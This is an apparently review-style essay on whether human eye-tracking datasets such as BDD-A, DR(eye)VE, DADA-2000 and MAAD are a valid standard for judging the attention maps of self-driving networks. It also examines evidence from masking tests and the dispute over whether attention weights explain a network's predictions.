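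### Where drivers look and where people expect them to look

Xia and colleagues had people watch 200 clips from DR(eye)VE to compare laboratory gaze with in-car gaze on the same footage. The laboratory gaze maps covered more of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the driver's own gaze did.

Some of that difference must come from pooling several viewers' gaze. Elsewhere, the team counts an object as attended if more than 20% of its bounding box lies where the map is at least five times as dense as a uniform map. Under that rule, and with BDD-A's blur, four gaze points in separate places cover an area 2.5 times as large as four points in the same place. A group of viewers would therefore cover more objects than one driver even if each viewer looked around no more than the driver did. *Where and What* (2022) compares the whole datasets and found almost no difference in coverage. About 40%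 of the detected objects in BDD-A fell within the viewers' focus (4.2 out of 10.5 per frame), compared with 39% in DR(eye)VE. But the two datasets were recorded on different roads, so the comparison on the same 200 clips is better evidence.

The team then asked judges to compare the driver's map with the laboratory map and choose the one closer to where a good driver would look. The judges chose the laboratory map in 71% of 736 trials. If the trials were independent, the margin of error is about three points, so the preference is well established.

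It is less clear what the judges preferred. They may have noticed that the laboratory map included a cyclist whom the driver never looked at. But the driver may have seen the cyclist in peripheral vision, which neither map records. The driver's map also had errors that the laboratory map did not, including the error from transferring gaze from the glasses to the roof camera. And because a pooled map can show attention on four things at once, some of the judges were probably comparing a real driver's gaze with a pattern that no single driver could produce.

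DR(eye)VE records where a driver looked, whereas the 71% measures which map better fits people's idea of where a driver should look. The team treats this result as evidence that the laboratory maps are the better reference. That may be right, since people with driving experience know a good deal about hazards, but they can still be wrong about what a driver needs to look at. For example, a judge who sees only a heat map could easily mistake a driver's reliance on peripheral vision for carelessness.

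Laboratory gaze also does not always fall where safety requires a driver to look. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* gives an example from BDD-A in which the map leaves out an approaching vehicle that deserved attention. *Looking at the Right Stuff* (2020) argues that gaze, whether recorded in a car or in a laboratory, does not fully describe what a driver should attend to. It proposes adding information about the objects in the scene.

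### What watching leaves out

The main objection to BDD-A is that its participants faced none of the demands of driving. They did not steer, and pressing the key did not slow the car.

Mackenzie and Harris (2015), in *Eye movements and hazard perception in active and passive driving*, compared driving with watching videos of driving. Of the 34 participants, whose average age was 22, some drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, while the others watched videos of the same routes made with the same software. Both groups pressed a button when they noticed a hazard, which was always an earlier collision blocking the road. The drivers scanned the road less than the watchers, looked closer to the front of the car, and took longer to detect the hazards.

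Mackenzie and Harris suggest two causes. Drivers need to look at certain places to control the car, partly because they tend to steer towards where they are looking, and this leaves less time for looking elsewhere. Driving also takes up attention, which narrows visual search. The direction of the effect fits both explanations, but its size on a real road is unknown because the simulator was a desktop screen with one kind of hazard. In their pilot study, *Characterizing visual attention during driving* (2014), they had already warned that passive tests might be of limited use for modelling how drivers look.

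The results offer another explanation besides pooling for the wider coverage of the laboratory maps, since each watcher may have had attention to spare for the pavement. This is an advantage for someone who wants a list of hazards, but a problem for someone who wants to know what a driver uses, because the gaze that steering requires is under-represented. A driving network has to steer as well as avoid hazards. If its attention map peaks on the road just ahead to follow the lane, its agreement with the watchers' gaze could fall even though the network is driving properly.

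Watching a video also restricts gaze to what is inside the frame. Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared DR(eye)VE with MAAD, a dataset recorded from people who watched the DR(eye)VE videos on a monitor. The two sets of gaze looked similar when the car had right of way. When it had to give way, the drivers often looked far to the side, through the side windows or at the mirrors, while the watchers looked nearer the centre of the picture. Many watchers did not notice a conflicting vehicle until it appeared on screen. Kotseruba and Tsotsos suspect the same is true of BDD-A, where many clips take place near junctions.

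Watchers scanned more widely than drivers in the simulator study and less widely in the road study. The results may differ because the simulator's drivers had only a single screen to look at, while the drivers on the road could turn their heads. Watchers probably look around more than drivers within the picture but miss everything outside it. This limit hardly matters for a network with a single forward camera, whose input also stops at the edge of the picture. But if a network has cameras all around the car, BDD-A has no gaze data for most of its input.

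Later datasets have kept the laboratory method despite these limits. According to *CoCAtt*, DADA-2000 and EyeCar both reused the BDD-A protocol for videos of accidents, which no one could ethically stage on a real road. BDD-A is also still used, for example as the "Safety" part of the gaze benchmark in *FocusDrive*, which adds language descriptions.

### A predictor trained on unusual frames

The gaze predictor that Xia and colleagues trained on BDD-A takes in three video frames a second. It passes each frame through AlexNet, an image network already trained to name objects in photographs, whose weights stay fixed. A few small layers reduce AlexNet's output from 256 feature maps to eight, and a recurrent layer combines these with information from earlier frames to produce a gaze map.

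The predictor was prone to centre bias. It easily settled on a fixed central map when trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. It also tended to attend only to the centre when the team used a recurrent layer that did not preserve the image's spatial layout.

Even a predictor that avoids this trap trains mostly on frames in which people look straight ahead, so the team showed it unusual frames more often. For each frame, they computed the KL divergence D between its gaze map and the average map for the same clip. D is high when something drew people's eyes away from where they usually looked in that clip. The sampling weight depends on D as follows.

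- Below D = 1, every frame gets the same low weight, so ordinary frames still appear occasionally.
- Between 1 and 3, the weight is inversely proportional to how common that value is. If frames near 1 are ten times as common as frames near 2.5, each of the rarer frames gets ten times the weight, and the two groups appear equally often in training.
- Above 3, the weight stops rising, to keep the predictor from overfitting to a few extreme frames.

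Training uses six-frame (two-second) sequences, each sampled with probability proportional to the sum of its frames' weights.

The method uses human gaze to identify important moments, which takes much less work than having people label every frame. But unusual gaze is an imperfect sign of danger. If the car ahead brakes sharply, everyone may keep looking at the centre of the road, and the frame will get a low weight although it is critical. Other frames have unusual gaze but are not critical, like those in DR(eye)VE that showed inattention or tracking errors.

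### Scores and pedestrians

On the BDD-A test clips, the predictor clearly beat both the mean map and the three-branch predictor trained on DR(eye)VE. The team did not retrain the three-branch predictor for this test.

| Map | KL (lower is better) | CC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean map of the training clips | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| DR(eye)VE-trained predictor | 1.95 | 0.50 |
| BDD-A predictor | 1.24 | 0.59 |

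The DR(eye)VE-trained predictor scored worse on KL than a map that never changes, but slightly better on CC. It was trained on gaze from one driver at a time, with narrow blurs, so it tended to predict attention in one place and almost none in the rest of the frame, which KL penalises heavily. Part of its poor KL score may therefore reflect how the two teams drew their maps rather than a failure to find the right objects.

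The training data matter more here than the design of the network. When Kotseruba and Tsotsos retrained the DR(eye)VE predictor on BDD-A, it reached a KL of 1.43 and a CC of 0.64. In the same tests, the predictor designed for BDD-A did worse, with 1.84 and 0.51, far short of its published scores. These results make the original ranking of the two designs doubtful, although the tests did not exactly repeat the original ones. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left out 135 faulty clips, used half a second of video as input, and note that the code for the frame weights is not available.

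Average scores are also a poor measure of attention to pedestrians. In the first version of the paper, the team replaced AlexNet with a copy that other researchers had trained further on driving video to predict how the car would move. The team expected this to help. The average KL hardly changed, rising from 1.27 to 1.30, but the share of pedestrians that the predictor attended to fell by 49%, to the level of the mean map. Xia and colleagues think this happened because drivers seldom have to swerve or brake for a pedestrian, so a network trained to minimise its average error can lose information about pedestrians with little effect on that error.

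The experiment also raises a concern about driving networks, because learning to predict the car's motion from many hours of human driving apparently made AlexNet's features less useful for finding pedestrians. The average agreement score did not reveal this problem. The gaze predictor used the output of only one AlexNet layer, which it processed through a few small layers of its own, so the driving network may have kept the information in some other form.

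Weighted sampling had the reverse effect. In the first version of the paper, it raised the average KL from 1.27 to 1.44, but the predictor attended to many more pedestrians, slightly more than people did. It also matched people's preference for faces, which help drivers judge whether someone is about to step out. The team measured this preference by comparing the attention on each part of a pedestrian with what the same place, relative to the road centre, would get with no object there. Human attention on the face was 6.2 times as high. In the revised paper the KL is down to 1.24, so better attention to pedestrians need not reduce average accuracy.

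A network could attend to many pedestrians simply by attending to all of them, so the team checked whether the predictor picked out the same ones as people. Viewers attended to 33% of all the pedestrians detected in the clips, but to 48% of those the predictor attended to (95% confidence interval 42% to 55%). The predictor is therefore selective. In one example, it attended to a person who was about to cross while on the phone and ignored a larger figure farther to the side.

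About half of the pedestrians the predictor attended to were ones viewers had ignored. Because it attended to roughly as many pedestrians as the viewers did, it must also have missed about half of those they looked at. Viewers differ among themselves, so perfect agreement is not the right target, but with as few as four viewers per clip it is hard to say how much agreement to expect. Without weighted sampling, 56% of the pedestrians the predictor attended to were ones viewers had also looked at, so the weighted predictor found more pedestrians by being somewhat less selective.

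Scores on BDD-A have improved only modestly since then. In the comparison of 16 methods by Liu and colleagues, the best KL is 1.04 and the best CC is 0.64. *FSDAM* (2025) reached 1.13 and 0.60 using only 90 gaze samples and a model already trained on images and text. Evidently, a model can learn much of what is predictable about these maps from very little gaze data. The remaining error may come from chance differences between small groups of viewers or from the rare frames that the dataset was meant to capture, and an average score cannot separate the two.

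### Are the predicted maps nearly indistinguishable from human ones?

The revised paper describes the predictor's maps as nearly indistinguishable from human ones, based on a second study in which judges compared the predicted map with the laboratory map and again chose the one closer to a good driver's attention. They chose the predicted map in 41% of 462 trials.

Judges who couldn't tell the maps apart would have chosen each about half the time. With 462 trials, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so 41% is clearly below 50%, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in 10,000 such studies. The margin would be somewhat wider if each judge's answers tended to go the same way. The judges evidently saw a difference and, on balance, preferred the human map.

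Xia and colleagues compared the 41% with the 29% of trials in which judges in the first study had preferred the driver's own gaze to the laboratory map. The predicted maps did significantly better. This shows that the predictor came closer to the laboratory standard than a driver on the road did, which is a much weaker claim than saying that its maps were nearly indistinguishable from that standard.

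Even a result of 50% would not have shown that people can't tell the predicted maps from the human ones, because the judges were asked which map was better, not which was human. A judge who could spot the predicted map every time, perhaps because it was smoother, might still have liked it just as much. To test whether people can tell them apart, a study has to ask which is which, as Palazzi and colleagues did with their blurred clips.

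Across the two studies, the gaze of someone who was actually driving ranked last. Judges preferred it to a laboratory map in 29% of trials, and they preferred a network's output to the same kind of map in 41%. They were rating how well each map matched their idea of a good driver, and the network, trained on gaze from people imagining themselves as instructors, had learnt to produce something close to that idea.

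## What gaze recordings miss: tasks, peripheral vision and overlooked hazards

Even an alert driver's gaze map can be a poor guide to what matters on the road. The recording may omit a glance or the reason for it, and people sometimes look at things without noticing them or notice things without looking directly at them. These problems concern two of the assumptions behind using gaze as a standard: that gaze shows what the driver used, and that a driving system should use the same things.

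### What the public recordings leave out

Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined four public datasets, DR(eye)VE, BDD-A, Look Both Ways and MAAD, to find out how well they capture the effect of a driver's task on gaze. A driver about to turn left at a junction looks in different places from one going straight on, even though both see the same road ahead. A gaze predictor can learn this difference only if it has information about the coming manoeuvre. None of the datasets had detailed task labels, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos added labels for the manoeuvre, the type of junction and who had priority.

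According to the labels, little of the data involves difficult driving. Turns and lane changes make up less than 7% of the frames in each dataset, and junctions about 7%. At 70% to 80% of the junctions, the driver was on the main road or had a green light and did not have to negotiate with anyone. DR(eye)VE has only 13 cases of giving way at traffic lights and 12 on motorway slip roads. Look Both Ways has also lost about a quarter of its frames, with the highest losses, 32% to 35%, during turns and lane changes.

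The recorded gaze is also sometimes in the wrong place. In DR(eye)VE, software transferred the driver's gaze from the glasses to the roof camera's video. Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared the results with positions corrected by hand, using 1,000 pairs of frames from each video. The median error was within 20 pixels for most videos, which is small in a picture 1,920 pixels wide. But over 13% of the frames contained much larger errors, and half of these exceeded 200 pixels, the limit that Palazzi and colleagues had calculated. The errors were worse at night, in rain and when the driver looked far to the side, as drivers do when they turn or give way. Another 3% of fixations were on the car's interior, so a glance at the speedometer could be recorded as a point on the road.

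Some glances land outside the picture. The cameras cover at most 120° from side to side, well short of the human visual field. The corrected version of DR(eye)VE takes gaze points that fall outside the frame and moves them to the nearest edge to preserve their direction. The gaze map then has a peak where the picture shows nothing to explain it.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos retrained several gaze predictors on the datasets and scored them separately for each situation. The table gives the KL divergence (lower is better) for SCOUT, their own predictor.

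| Situation | DR(eye)VE | BDD-A |
|---|---|---|
| Holding speed and lane | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Slowing down | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| Turning or changing lane at steady speed | 1.61 | 1.11 |
| Turning or changing lane while changing speed | 1.99 | 1.07 |
| Stopped | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| Junction without lights, right of way | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Junction without lights, giving way | 3.11 | 1.25 |

On DR(eye)VE, SCOUT's error at junctions without lights is nearly three times as high when the driver has to give way. This difference isn't visible in the average of 1.07 for the whole test set. If turns and lane changes make up 7% of the frames, an extra nat of error in each of them raises the average by only 0.07.

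Kotseruba and Tsotsos argue that the main causes of the gap are the missing side views and the lost gaze data. The much smaller gap in BDD-A fits this account, since its viewers could look only at what the camera had filmed. A lack of examples is an unlikely cause, because Kotseruba and Tsotsos found no significant correlation between how common a situation was and how well the predictors did. Complicated traffic is also unlikely, because only 22% to 27% of the turning and yielding scenes contained a vehicle in conflict with the driver's.

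The evidence is indirect, however, and a correlation across a handful of situations could easily miss a real effect. Scores are also poor when the car is stopped and the driver can look almost anywhere, so some of the error may come from unpredictable gaze. If the explanation is right, collecting more turns will not help much unless the recordings also improve. Kotseruba and Tsotsos recommend filming 180° around the car, recording steering and indicators, and giving laboratory viewers the same instructions as drivers on the road. They extend their conclusions to research on explaining driving networks, which uses similar data. A network that scores badly in a turn may therefore be attending to the right things while the gaze map is wrong.

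### DADA-2000: does gaze reach the hazard in time?

The DADA-2000 dataset contains 2,000 accident videos, mostly from video-sharing sites. They total 6.1 hours and show 54 kinds of accident. For *DADA-2000*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2019) recorded the gaze of 20 people with at least three years' driving experience, who watched the videos in a laboratory and imagined that they were driving. At least five people watched each clip. The team also marked the object involved in each crash and an accident window, which lasts 2.2 seconds on average. The window starts when half of the object has come into view and ends when traffic returns to normal.

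Viewers watched each video twice, first without instructions and then after being told to find the object that would crash. The team measured the distance from the peak of the combined gaze map to the centre of that object. A clip counted as a success if the peak was within 300 pixels of the centre for more than half of the frames in the first third of the accident window. The success rate was 84% without the instruction and 80% with it. With a 100-pixel limit, it was about 35% either way.

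The right threshold depends on the object. Fang and colleagues justify a threshold of 300 pixels, a fifth of the picture's width, by arguing that a car about to crash often fills much of the view. For a pedestrian, a threshold that wide would count many misses as hits. A tight threshold would count hits as misses, because viewers tended to look at a pedestrian's head or feet rather than the centre of the body.

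Fang and colleagues suggest that the instruction made little difference because sudden movement draws the eye anyway. But the viewers also watched 40 clips in a row, as far as possible all of the same kind of accident, so after the first few they could guess what was coming, unlike a driver on a real road.

In *DADA*, a follow-up on the same videos, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2019) measured how long gaze took to reach the crash object after the window opened. Across 26 kinds of accident, the longest average delay was 13 frames, or 0.43 seconds, when the car with the camera hit a motorcycle. At 50 km/h a car travels about six metres in that time. When a motorcycle scraped a lorry, gaze reached the crash object before the window opened. The averages include only clips in which software could detect the crash object, so they probably leave out many of the scenes where it was hardest to see.

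A gaze predictor trained on these recordings reached the crash object sooner than the viewers in some kinds of accident and later in others. It reached pedestrians crossing the road before the accident window began. Some early hits may be due to centre bias, since a predicted gaze map that stays near the middle will often cover the car ahead before anyone looks at it, but this is less likely for pedestrians, who usually come from the side. Whatever the cause, a frame-by-frame agreement score would count an early response as an error because people had not looked there yet.

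### MAAD: estimating what a person is aware of

Looking quickly is of little use if the person doesn't take in what they see. In *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate "attended awareness", meaning the parts of a scene that someone has recently attended to and is probably still aware of. They showed 6.2 hours of DR(eye)VE video to 23 people with driving licences and recorded 24.5 hours of gaze. The viewers had to watch for risks, like a safety driver in an autonomous car. For about 30% of the gaze data, the team made the task harder by blurring the video, turning it upside down, adding text to read, or telling viewers to look only at the road and not at cars or people.

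Annotators then watched 53,983 snippets of about ten seconds with the viewer's gaze drawn on the video. They rated how likely the viewer was to be aware of a marked spot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings averaged 0.72 for ordinary viewing, 0.59 when there was text to read and 0.54 when viewers looked only at the road.

From the video and the gaze, a network learned to produce an awareness map M. A gaze map drops a place soon after the eyes leave it, but in M awareness lasts longer, moves with the object and gradually fades. The fading comes from a penalty during training:

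((1 − ε) M(x, t) − M(x, t + 1))²

With ε = 0.2 and five frames a second, the penalty is smallest when awareness of a spot falls by a fifth from one frame to the next. Other penalties keep the map smooth and total awareness steady. The network's mean squared error against the annotators' ratings was about 0.14, compared with 0.36 to 0.46 for a simpler method that blurred past gaze and moved it along with the picture.

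When the team removed the fading penalty, the error fell to 0.07, but the map no longer picked out particular places and greatly overestimated awareness. The ratings average about 0.64, so a map that shows awareness almost everywhere can score well. Gopinath and colleagues point out that overestimating awareness is dangerous in a warning system, which might fail to warn the driver about a pedestrian they had not seen.

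A more basic problem is that nobody asked the viewers what they had noticed. The annotators inferred this from gaze, under instructions to count a spot only if the gaze had come near it. Training also raised the model's awareness estimate wherever the viewer looked. MAAD therefore treats a viewer who looks at a cyclist as probably aware of the cyclist, and it cannot detect when a viewer notices the cyclist through peripheral vision alone. It improves on a gaze map by adding memory, but it can't show how often people look at something without noticing it, or notice something without looking at it.

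### CoCAtt: gaze when the driver's mind is elsewhere

*CoCAtt* describes an experiment that deliberately distracted drivers. Eleven people aged 19 to 28 used a simulator with a steering wheel, sometimes driving and sometimes supervising while the software drove. The dataset covers 11.9 hours on one simulated map. At intervals, a voice read out a time, such as 10:30, and the participant had to say whether a clock's hands would form an acute angle at that time. The task required no looking, so any change in gaze came from mental distraction.

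Distracted participants looked more at the centre of the scene and less at the rear-view mirror. The planned manoeuvre had a stronger effect than distraction. For example, drivers about to turn left looked more to the right for oncoming cars. These findings come from averaged heat maps of a small, young group, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

Giving a gaze predictor the planned turn as input barely improved its scores, raising CC from 0.47 to 0.48 and lowering KL from 1.58 to 1.56. Information about whether the driver was distracted changed neither score to two decimal places. Glances at a mirror or a side road may matter a great deal for safety, but they make up too little of the gaze to affect an average much.

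The pull towards the centre is a problem for agreement scores because a network with a nearly fixed central map would probably agree better with distracted drivers than with alert ones. DR(eye)VE's label for inattentive gaze would probably miss this kind of distraction, since the driver's eyes stay on the road.

### Noticing without looking

Drivers can notice other road users without looking at them. *Measuring Driver Perception* reports a study of this in real traffic in Delft, where 13 drivers made 91 left turns in a car that tracked both their gaze and the surrounding road users. After each turn, the driver parked and tried to identify the road users they had just encountered from a set of pictures that included decoys.

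The drivers' gaze never came within 10° of 165 road users, but they recognised 30 of these, or 18%. They wrongly chose only 7% of the decoys, so guessing does not explain the result. They recognised only 35% of the road users even when their gaze had come within 2°. The test came about a minute after the turn, so forgetting probably lowered both recognition rates. Drivers may also have glanced at a few of the 165 before the car's cameras detected them, which would make the 18% slightly too high as a measure of peripheral vision.

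The study also suggests that a gaze map can leave out road users who matter. One of the researchers judged which road users mattered for each turn, mainly by who had to give way to whom. For 27% of those who mattered, the driver's gaze never came within 2° of them, yet the team saw no unsafe driving.

Vater and colleagues warn against treating a missing fixation as evidence that someone was unaware of an object. They cite an experiment in which drivers responded to a hazard before fixating it. A driver who looks straight at a suddenly stopping car before braking loses time. Bickerdt, Wendland and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the tracked line of sight*, say that drivers rely heavily on peripheral vision in sudden, critical manoeuvres. They add that the usual estimates of its limits do not apply to ordinary driving because they come from isolated targets and a fixed gaze. The delay of up to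 0.43 seconds in DADA-2000 may therefore overstate how long people took to notice the danger.

### Looking without registering

People also look at things and fail to register them. Accident researchers call this "looked but failed to see" and often use it to explain crashes in which a driver pulls out in front of a motorcycle. *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019) tested this explanation in three experiments in a simulator built around a real car. Drivers failed to report an approaching motorcycle on 13% to 18% of occasions.

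The third experiment used eye-tracking glasses to check whether drivers had looked at the motorcycle. The team first found the distance at which each of 45 drivers would pull out in front of approaching traffic about half the time. Vehicles then approached from that distance, and the simulation stopped as soon as the driver began to pull out. The driver then had to say which vehicles were coming. Sixteen drivers failed to report a motorcycle, and 11 of them had fixated on it for at least 60 milliseconds.

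For those 11 drivers, Robbins and colleagues compared the missed motorcycle with one that the same driver had reported. The number and length of fixations did not differ significantly. After their last look at a missed motorcycle, however, drivers made significantly more large head movements (an average of 1.55, compared with 0.64 for a reported one) and took significantly longer to pull out (2.2 seconds, compared with 1.0). The team concludes that some drivers may have seen the motorcycle and then forgotten it while checking the rest of the junction.

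The result does not settle whether the failure was one of memory. A driver who has noticed a motorcycle has good reason to check it again before pulling out, which would make the last look more recent. The shorter gap would then result from noticing the motorcycle, rather than explain why the driver remembered it. With only 11 drivers, the experiment cannot rule this out.

Under either explanation, a gaze map would show a peak on a motorcycle that the driver could not report moments later. The peak is in a sensible place, because a driving system should account for the motorcycle, but it does not show that the driver used the information. A network could fail in the same way by giving the motorcycle a large attention weight and pulling out anyway.

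### A network without a fovea

Even a perfect record of what drivers used might not be the right standard for a driving network. Gaze partly shows how a person collects information. A network with cameras all around the car already has that information, and its attention map is supposed to show how the network uses it.

Suppose a driver at a junction looks left for a second and then right for a second, while a network attends equally to both sides throughout. Divide the view into two halves, and let the human map have 0.9 on the side where the driver is looking and 0.1 on the other. The network's map has 0.5 on each. The KL divergence is

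0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

in every frame, although over the two seconds both divide their attention equally. Averaging the maps over the whole manoeuvre would remove this disagreement, but the average would no longer show whether the network responded to a hazard at the right moment.

Gaze and saliency maps also disagree when drivers check empty roads. These checks are probably common, because most turning and yielding scenes in the public datasets contain no conflicting vehicle. Blurring an empty side road in the network's input may not change the planned path, in which case the saliency map will show nothing there, while the driver's gaze map will still have a peak. The maps then differ even though neither the driver nor the network has made a mistake.

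The difference in sensing between drivers and networks is only a partial objection to using gaze as a reference, because many networks shrink their images or pass on only part of the information, so they can still miss a distant cyclist. *Measuring Driver Perception* notes that machine vision can process the whole scene without tiring, but works reliably only in conditions similar to its training data. Disagreement with gaze may therefore reflect either a better view of the road or a real failure, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

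### Agreement on rare hazards

Gaze may still be informative when something dangerous happens. In DADA-2000, viewers' fixations moved closer together when the crash object appeared, which Fang and colleagues call the "common focusing effect". If five people suddenly look at the same motorcycle near the edge of the picture, something there probably matters. A network whose attention map is always centred would miss it, so a network is less likely to match human gaze by chance at such moments than on an empty motorway.

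In the Delft data, half of the 706 road users analyzed mattered for the turn. Among those the driver looked at directly, 72% mattered, compared with 27% of the rest. A direct look is therefore fairly good evidence that a road user matters, but road users shouldn't be ignored just because the driver didn't look directly at them.

This suggests a one-sided test that penalizes a network for missing a hazard that several people looked at, but not for also attending to other things. The usual scores also penalize the extra attention, because each map has to sum to 1 and any attention the network gives to a second hazard reduces the share left for the first.

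Such a test would still depend on people noticing the hazard. *Measuring Driver Perception* points out that typical gaze is a reasonable standard in normal conditions but may fail when a situation defies expectations, as rare hazards often do. DADA-2000 includes labels for the crash objects, so researchers can check directly whether a network attends to them. Gaze is more useful in unlabelled video, where researchers can find moments to examine by looking for times when several people looked at the same unexpected place.

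## Whether attention maps show what a network uses

The third assumption behind using gaze as a reference is that a network's attention map shows what affects its driving. Researchers can check this without gaze data, by altering the regions the map marks as important.

### Masking the attention of a steering network

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, ran this check on a network that steers from a single front camera. The network shrinks each frame to 80 by 160 pixels, and five convolutional layers turn it into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, each described by 64 numbers. A component with a memory of earlier frames scores each cell, and a softmax turns the 200 scores into attention weights. The network multiplies each cell's numbers by its weight. Most attention layers then add the cells together, but Kim and Canny kept them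 separate, which preserved their positions and made the steering more accurate. The network uses the result to predict how tightly the car should turn.

The grid of weights is coarse, so Kim and Canny enlarged it to the size of the frame and smoothed it. They scattered 500 points over the result, more densely where the weights were high, and used a clustering algorithm to group nearby points into blobs. Then they outlined one blob at a time, blacked out the pixels inside and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. If a blob had little effect on the prediction, they removed it from the map.

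In recordings from the company Comma.ai, 62% of the places that stood out on the attention map had no effect on the steering. In recordings from a Hyundai research centre, the figure was 58%.

Kim and Canny do not treat these blobs as malfunctions, because the attention layer has to pass on everything that might matter and later layers determine what does. For example, the network gives weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. Drivers look at such places too, so a gaze map and a raw attention map could both highlight a hedge that influenced neither the driver nor the network.

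The percentages are rough. They count blobs rather than attention weight, and a few large blobs may hold most of the weight. The paper gives no threshold for "no effect", and in one place it describes the masking as setting the attention weights to zero instead of the pixels. The test measures loss of accuracy, so a region that pulled the steering the wrong way could be counted as having no effect. Like blurring, masking one blob at a time can miss features that can substitute for each other, such as the lane markings on either side of the car, which would make the share of blobs with no effect too high. A black patch is unlike anything in the training video and may disturb the steering by itself, which would make the share too low.

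Kim and Canny also found that networks with visibly different attention maps steered about equally well, which shows how loosely the map is related to the driving. During training, a penalty encourages the network to spread its attention over more of the view, and they tried three strengths. Stronger penalties produced wider attention, but the average steering error on the Comma.ai test drives was 2.52°, 2.56° and 2.44°. The maps would presumably have differed in how well they agreed with human gaze, although Kim and Canny recorded no gaze. They did note that the network attends to lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead, as human drivers do, but they judged this from how the maps look.

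### The dispute over attention weights

Natural language processing researchers have argued at length over whether attention weights explain what a network does. The networks in the original dispute classify texts, for instance film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and their attention weights show how much emphasis each word receives.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank words much as other measures of importance do. In networks with a recurrent layer, which mixes information between words, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients, one such measure, was below 0.5 on every dataset. It was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In simpler networks, the correlation for film reviews was about 0.65, probably because these networks do not mix information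 between words.

Jain and Wallace's strongest argument comes from a second test. They kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one hostile film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". They found a second set that emphasised "was", and the network remained just as sure that the review was hostile. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the prediction by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. If contradictory maps produce the same output, neither can be presented as the reason for it. There were exceptions. When a hospital note contained the few words that identify a diabetic patient, moving the weights away from those words changed the prediction a great deal.

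Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights did not come from any working network. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the component that computes the weights and chosen new weights separately for each text. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer.

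Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while using different weights. This worked, but the weights differed less from the originals than those found in the earlier search. They then used each set of weights in a simpler network that saw every word without its context, and measured how well it classified the texts. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The alternative weights did worse than the originals on three of the four datasets. This is the best evidence for their side, because it shows that the original weights held information about which words matter that a different network could use. They concede that alternative weights exist and that researchers should be wary of treating attention as the only true explanation of a prediction.

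They also proposed a simple first check: give every word the same weight and see whether the network performs worse. On two news datasets its performance hardly changed, so the attention map there describes a component that the network does not need. Kim and Canny's results allow a similar comparison because they also trained their steering network without attention. On the Hyundai drives, attention cut the average error from 1.57° to between 1.18° and 1.25°. On drives released by Udacity, the error was 4.15° without attention and between 4.15° and 4.19° with it. Comparing the attention map with human gaze would therefore make some sense for the Hyundai drives but very little for the Udacity drives.

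The two sides were partly answering different questions. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction does not depend on one particular set of attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention weights are not arbitrary. Both can be true of a driving network, which also reduces many weighted regions to a few numbers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) recounts a later argument that whether attention shows what a network uses depends heavily on the task, which is a reason to test each kind of driving network separately.

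Even a region that clearly matters may have the opposite effect from the one the map suggests. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the most heavily weighted parts of the input and checked whether the network's confidence in its answer fell, as one would expect. Confidence often rose instead, including on questions about pictures, so the highlighted region had been counting against the answer. Raw attention weights did worst of the nine kinds of explanation they tested. These weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish support from opposition. For example, if a network brakes for a pedestrian while giving a large weight to a green light, the light may be pushing it to drive on, but a viewer could not tell this from the map.

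### Recent tests on driving networks

Papers on driving networks still present attention maps as evidence of sound driving. *Latent-WAM* (2026) shows maps concentrated on lane markings and drivable areas, and concludes that its network has learnt to focus on what the task requires. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) similarly describes using saliency maps to determine whether a network pays attention to the correct road features. Kim and Canny's masking test shows why attention maps alone cannot establish this.

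Attention sometimes falls on regions that clearly don't matter for driving. In *Discrete-WAM* (2026), a driving model from the car maker Xiaomi EV, some of the attention lands on the sky, which the paper interprets as an attention sink. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a layer that uses nothing from the image must still put its weight somewhere, and networks often put it on an uninformative region. If that is right, a score for agreement with human gaze would penalise the model for weights that have little to do with its driving.

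Several papers from 2026 go further and report interventions on the network. *VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that divides the views from three cameras into 1,530 cells and uses attention to decide which cells to draw on. Replacing the 5% of cells with the largest attention weights moved the planned path by 0.717 metres, while replacing randomly chosen cells moved it by 0.066 metres. The weights in this planner therefore identify influential cells.

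A cell can influence the system's output even if the object shown there does not, because its values come partly from the last layer of a vision-language model, which has already mixed information from across the image. To test whether a parked van matters, for example, someone would have to remove it from the camera image and rerun the whole system.

In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) changed the attention of Alpamayo-R1, a model that produces both written reasoning and a path. They raised its attention scores for the image patches that covered a detected road user. In 50 synthetic lane-change scenes, larger increases moved the path further. Raising the scores in the first 8 layers moved the path by 2.0 centimetres, while raising them in all 36 layers moved it by 67.6 centimetres.

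Attention in this model can affect the driving, contrary to what the text experiments might suggest. The choice of layer matters, because a map from the early layers would display weights that have almost no influence on the path. A more serious problem for using gaze as a standard is that the path tended to shift towards the road user that received the extra attention. Raising a network's attention to a cyclist would improve its agreement with a driver who was watching the cyclist, but could also bring the car closer to the cyclist.

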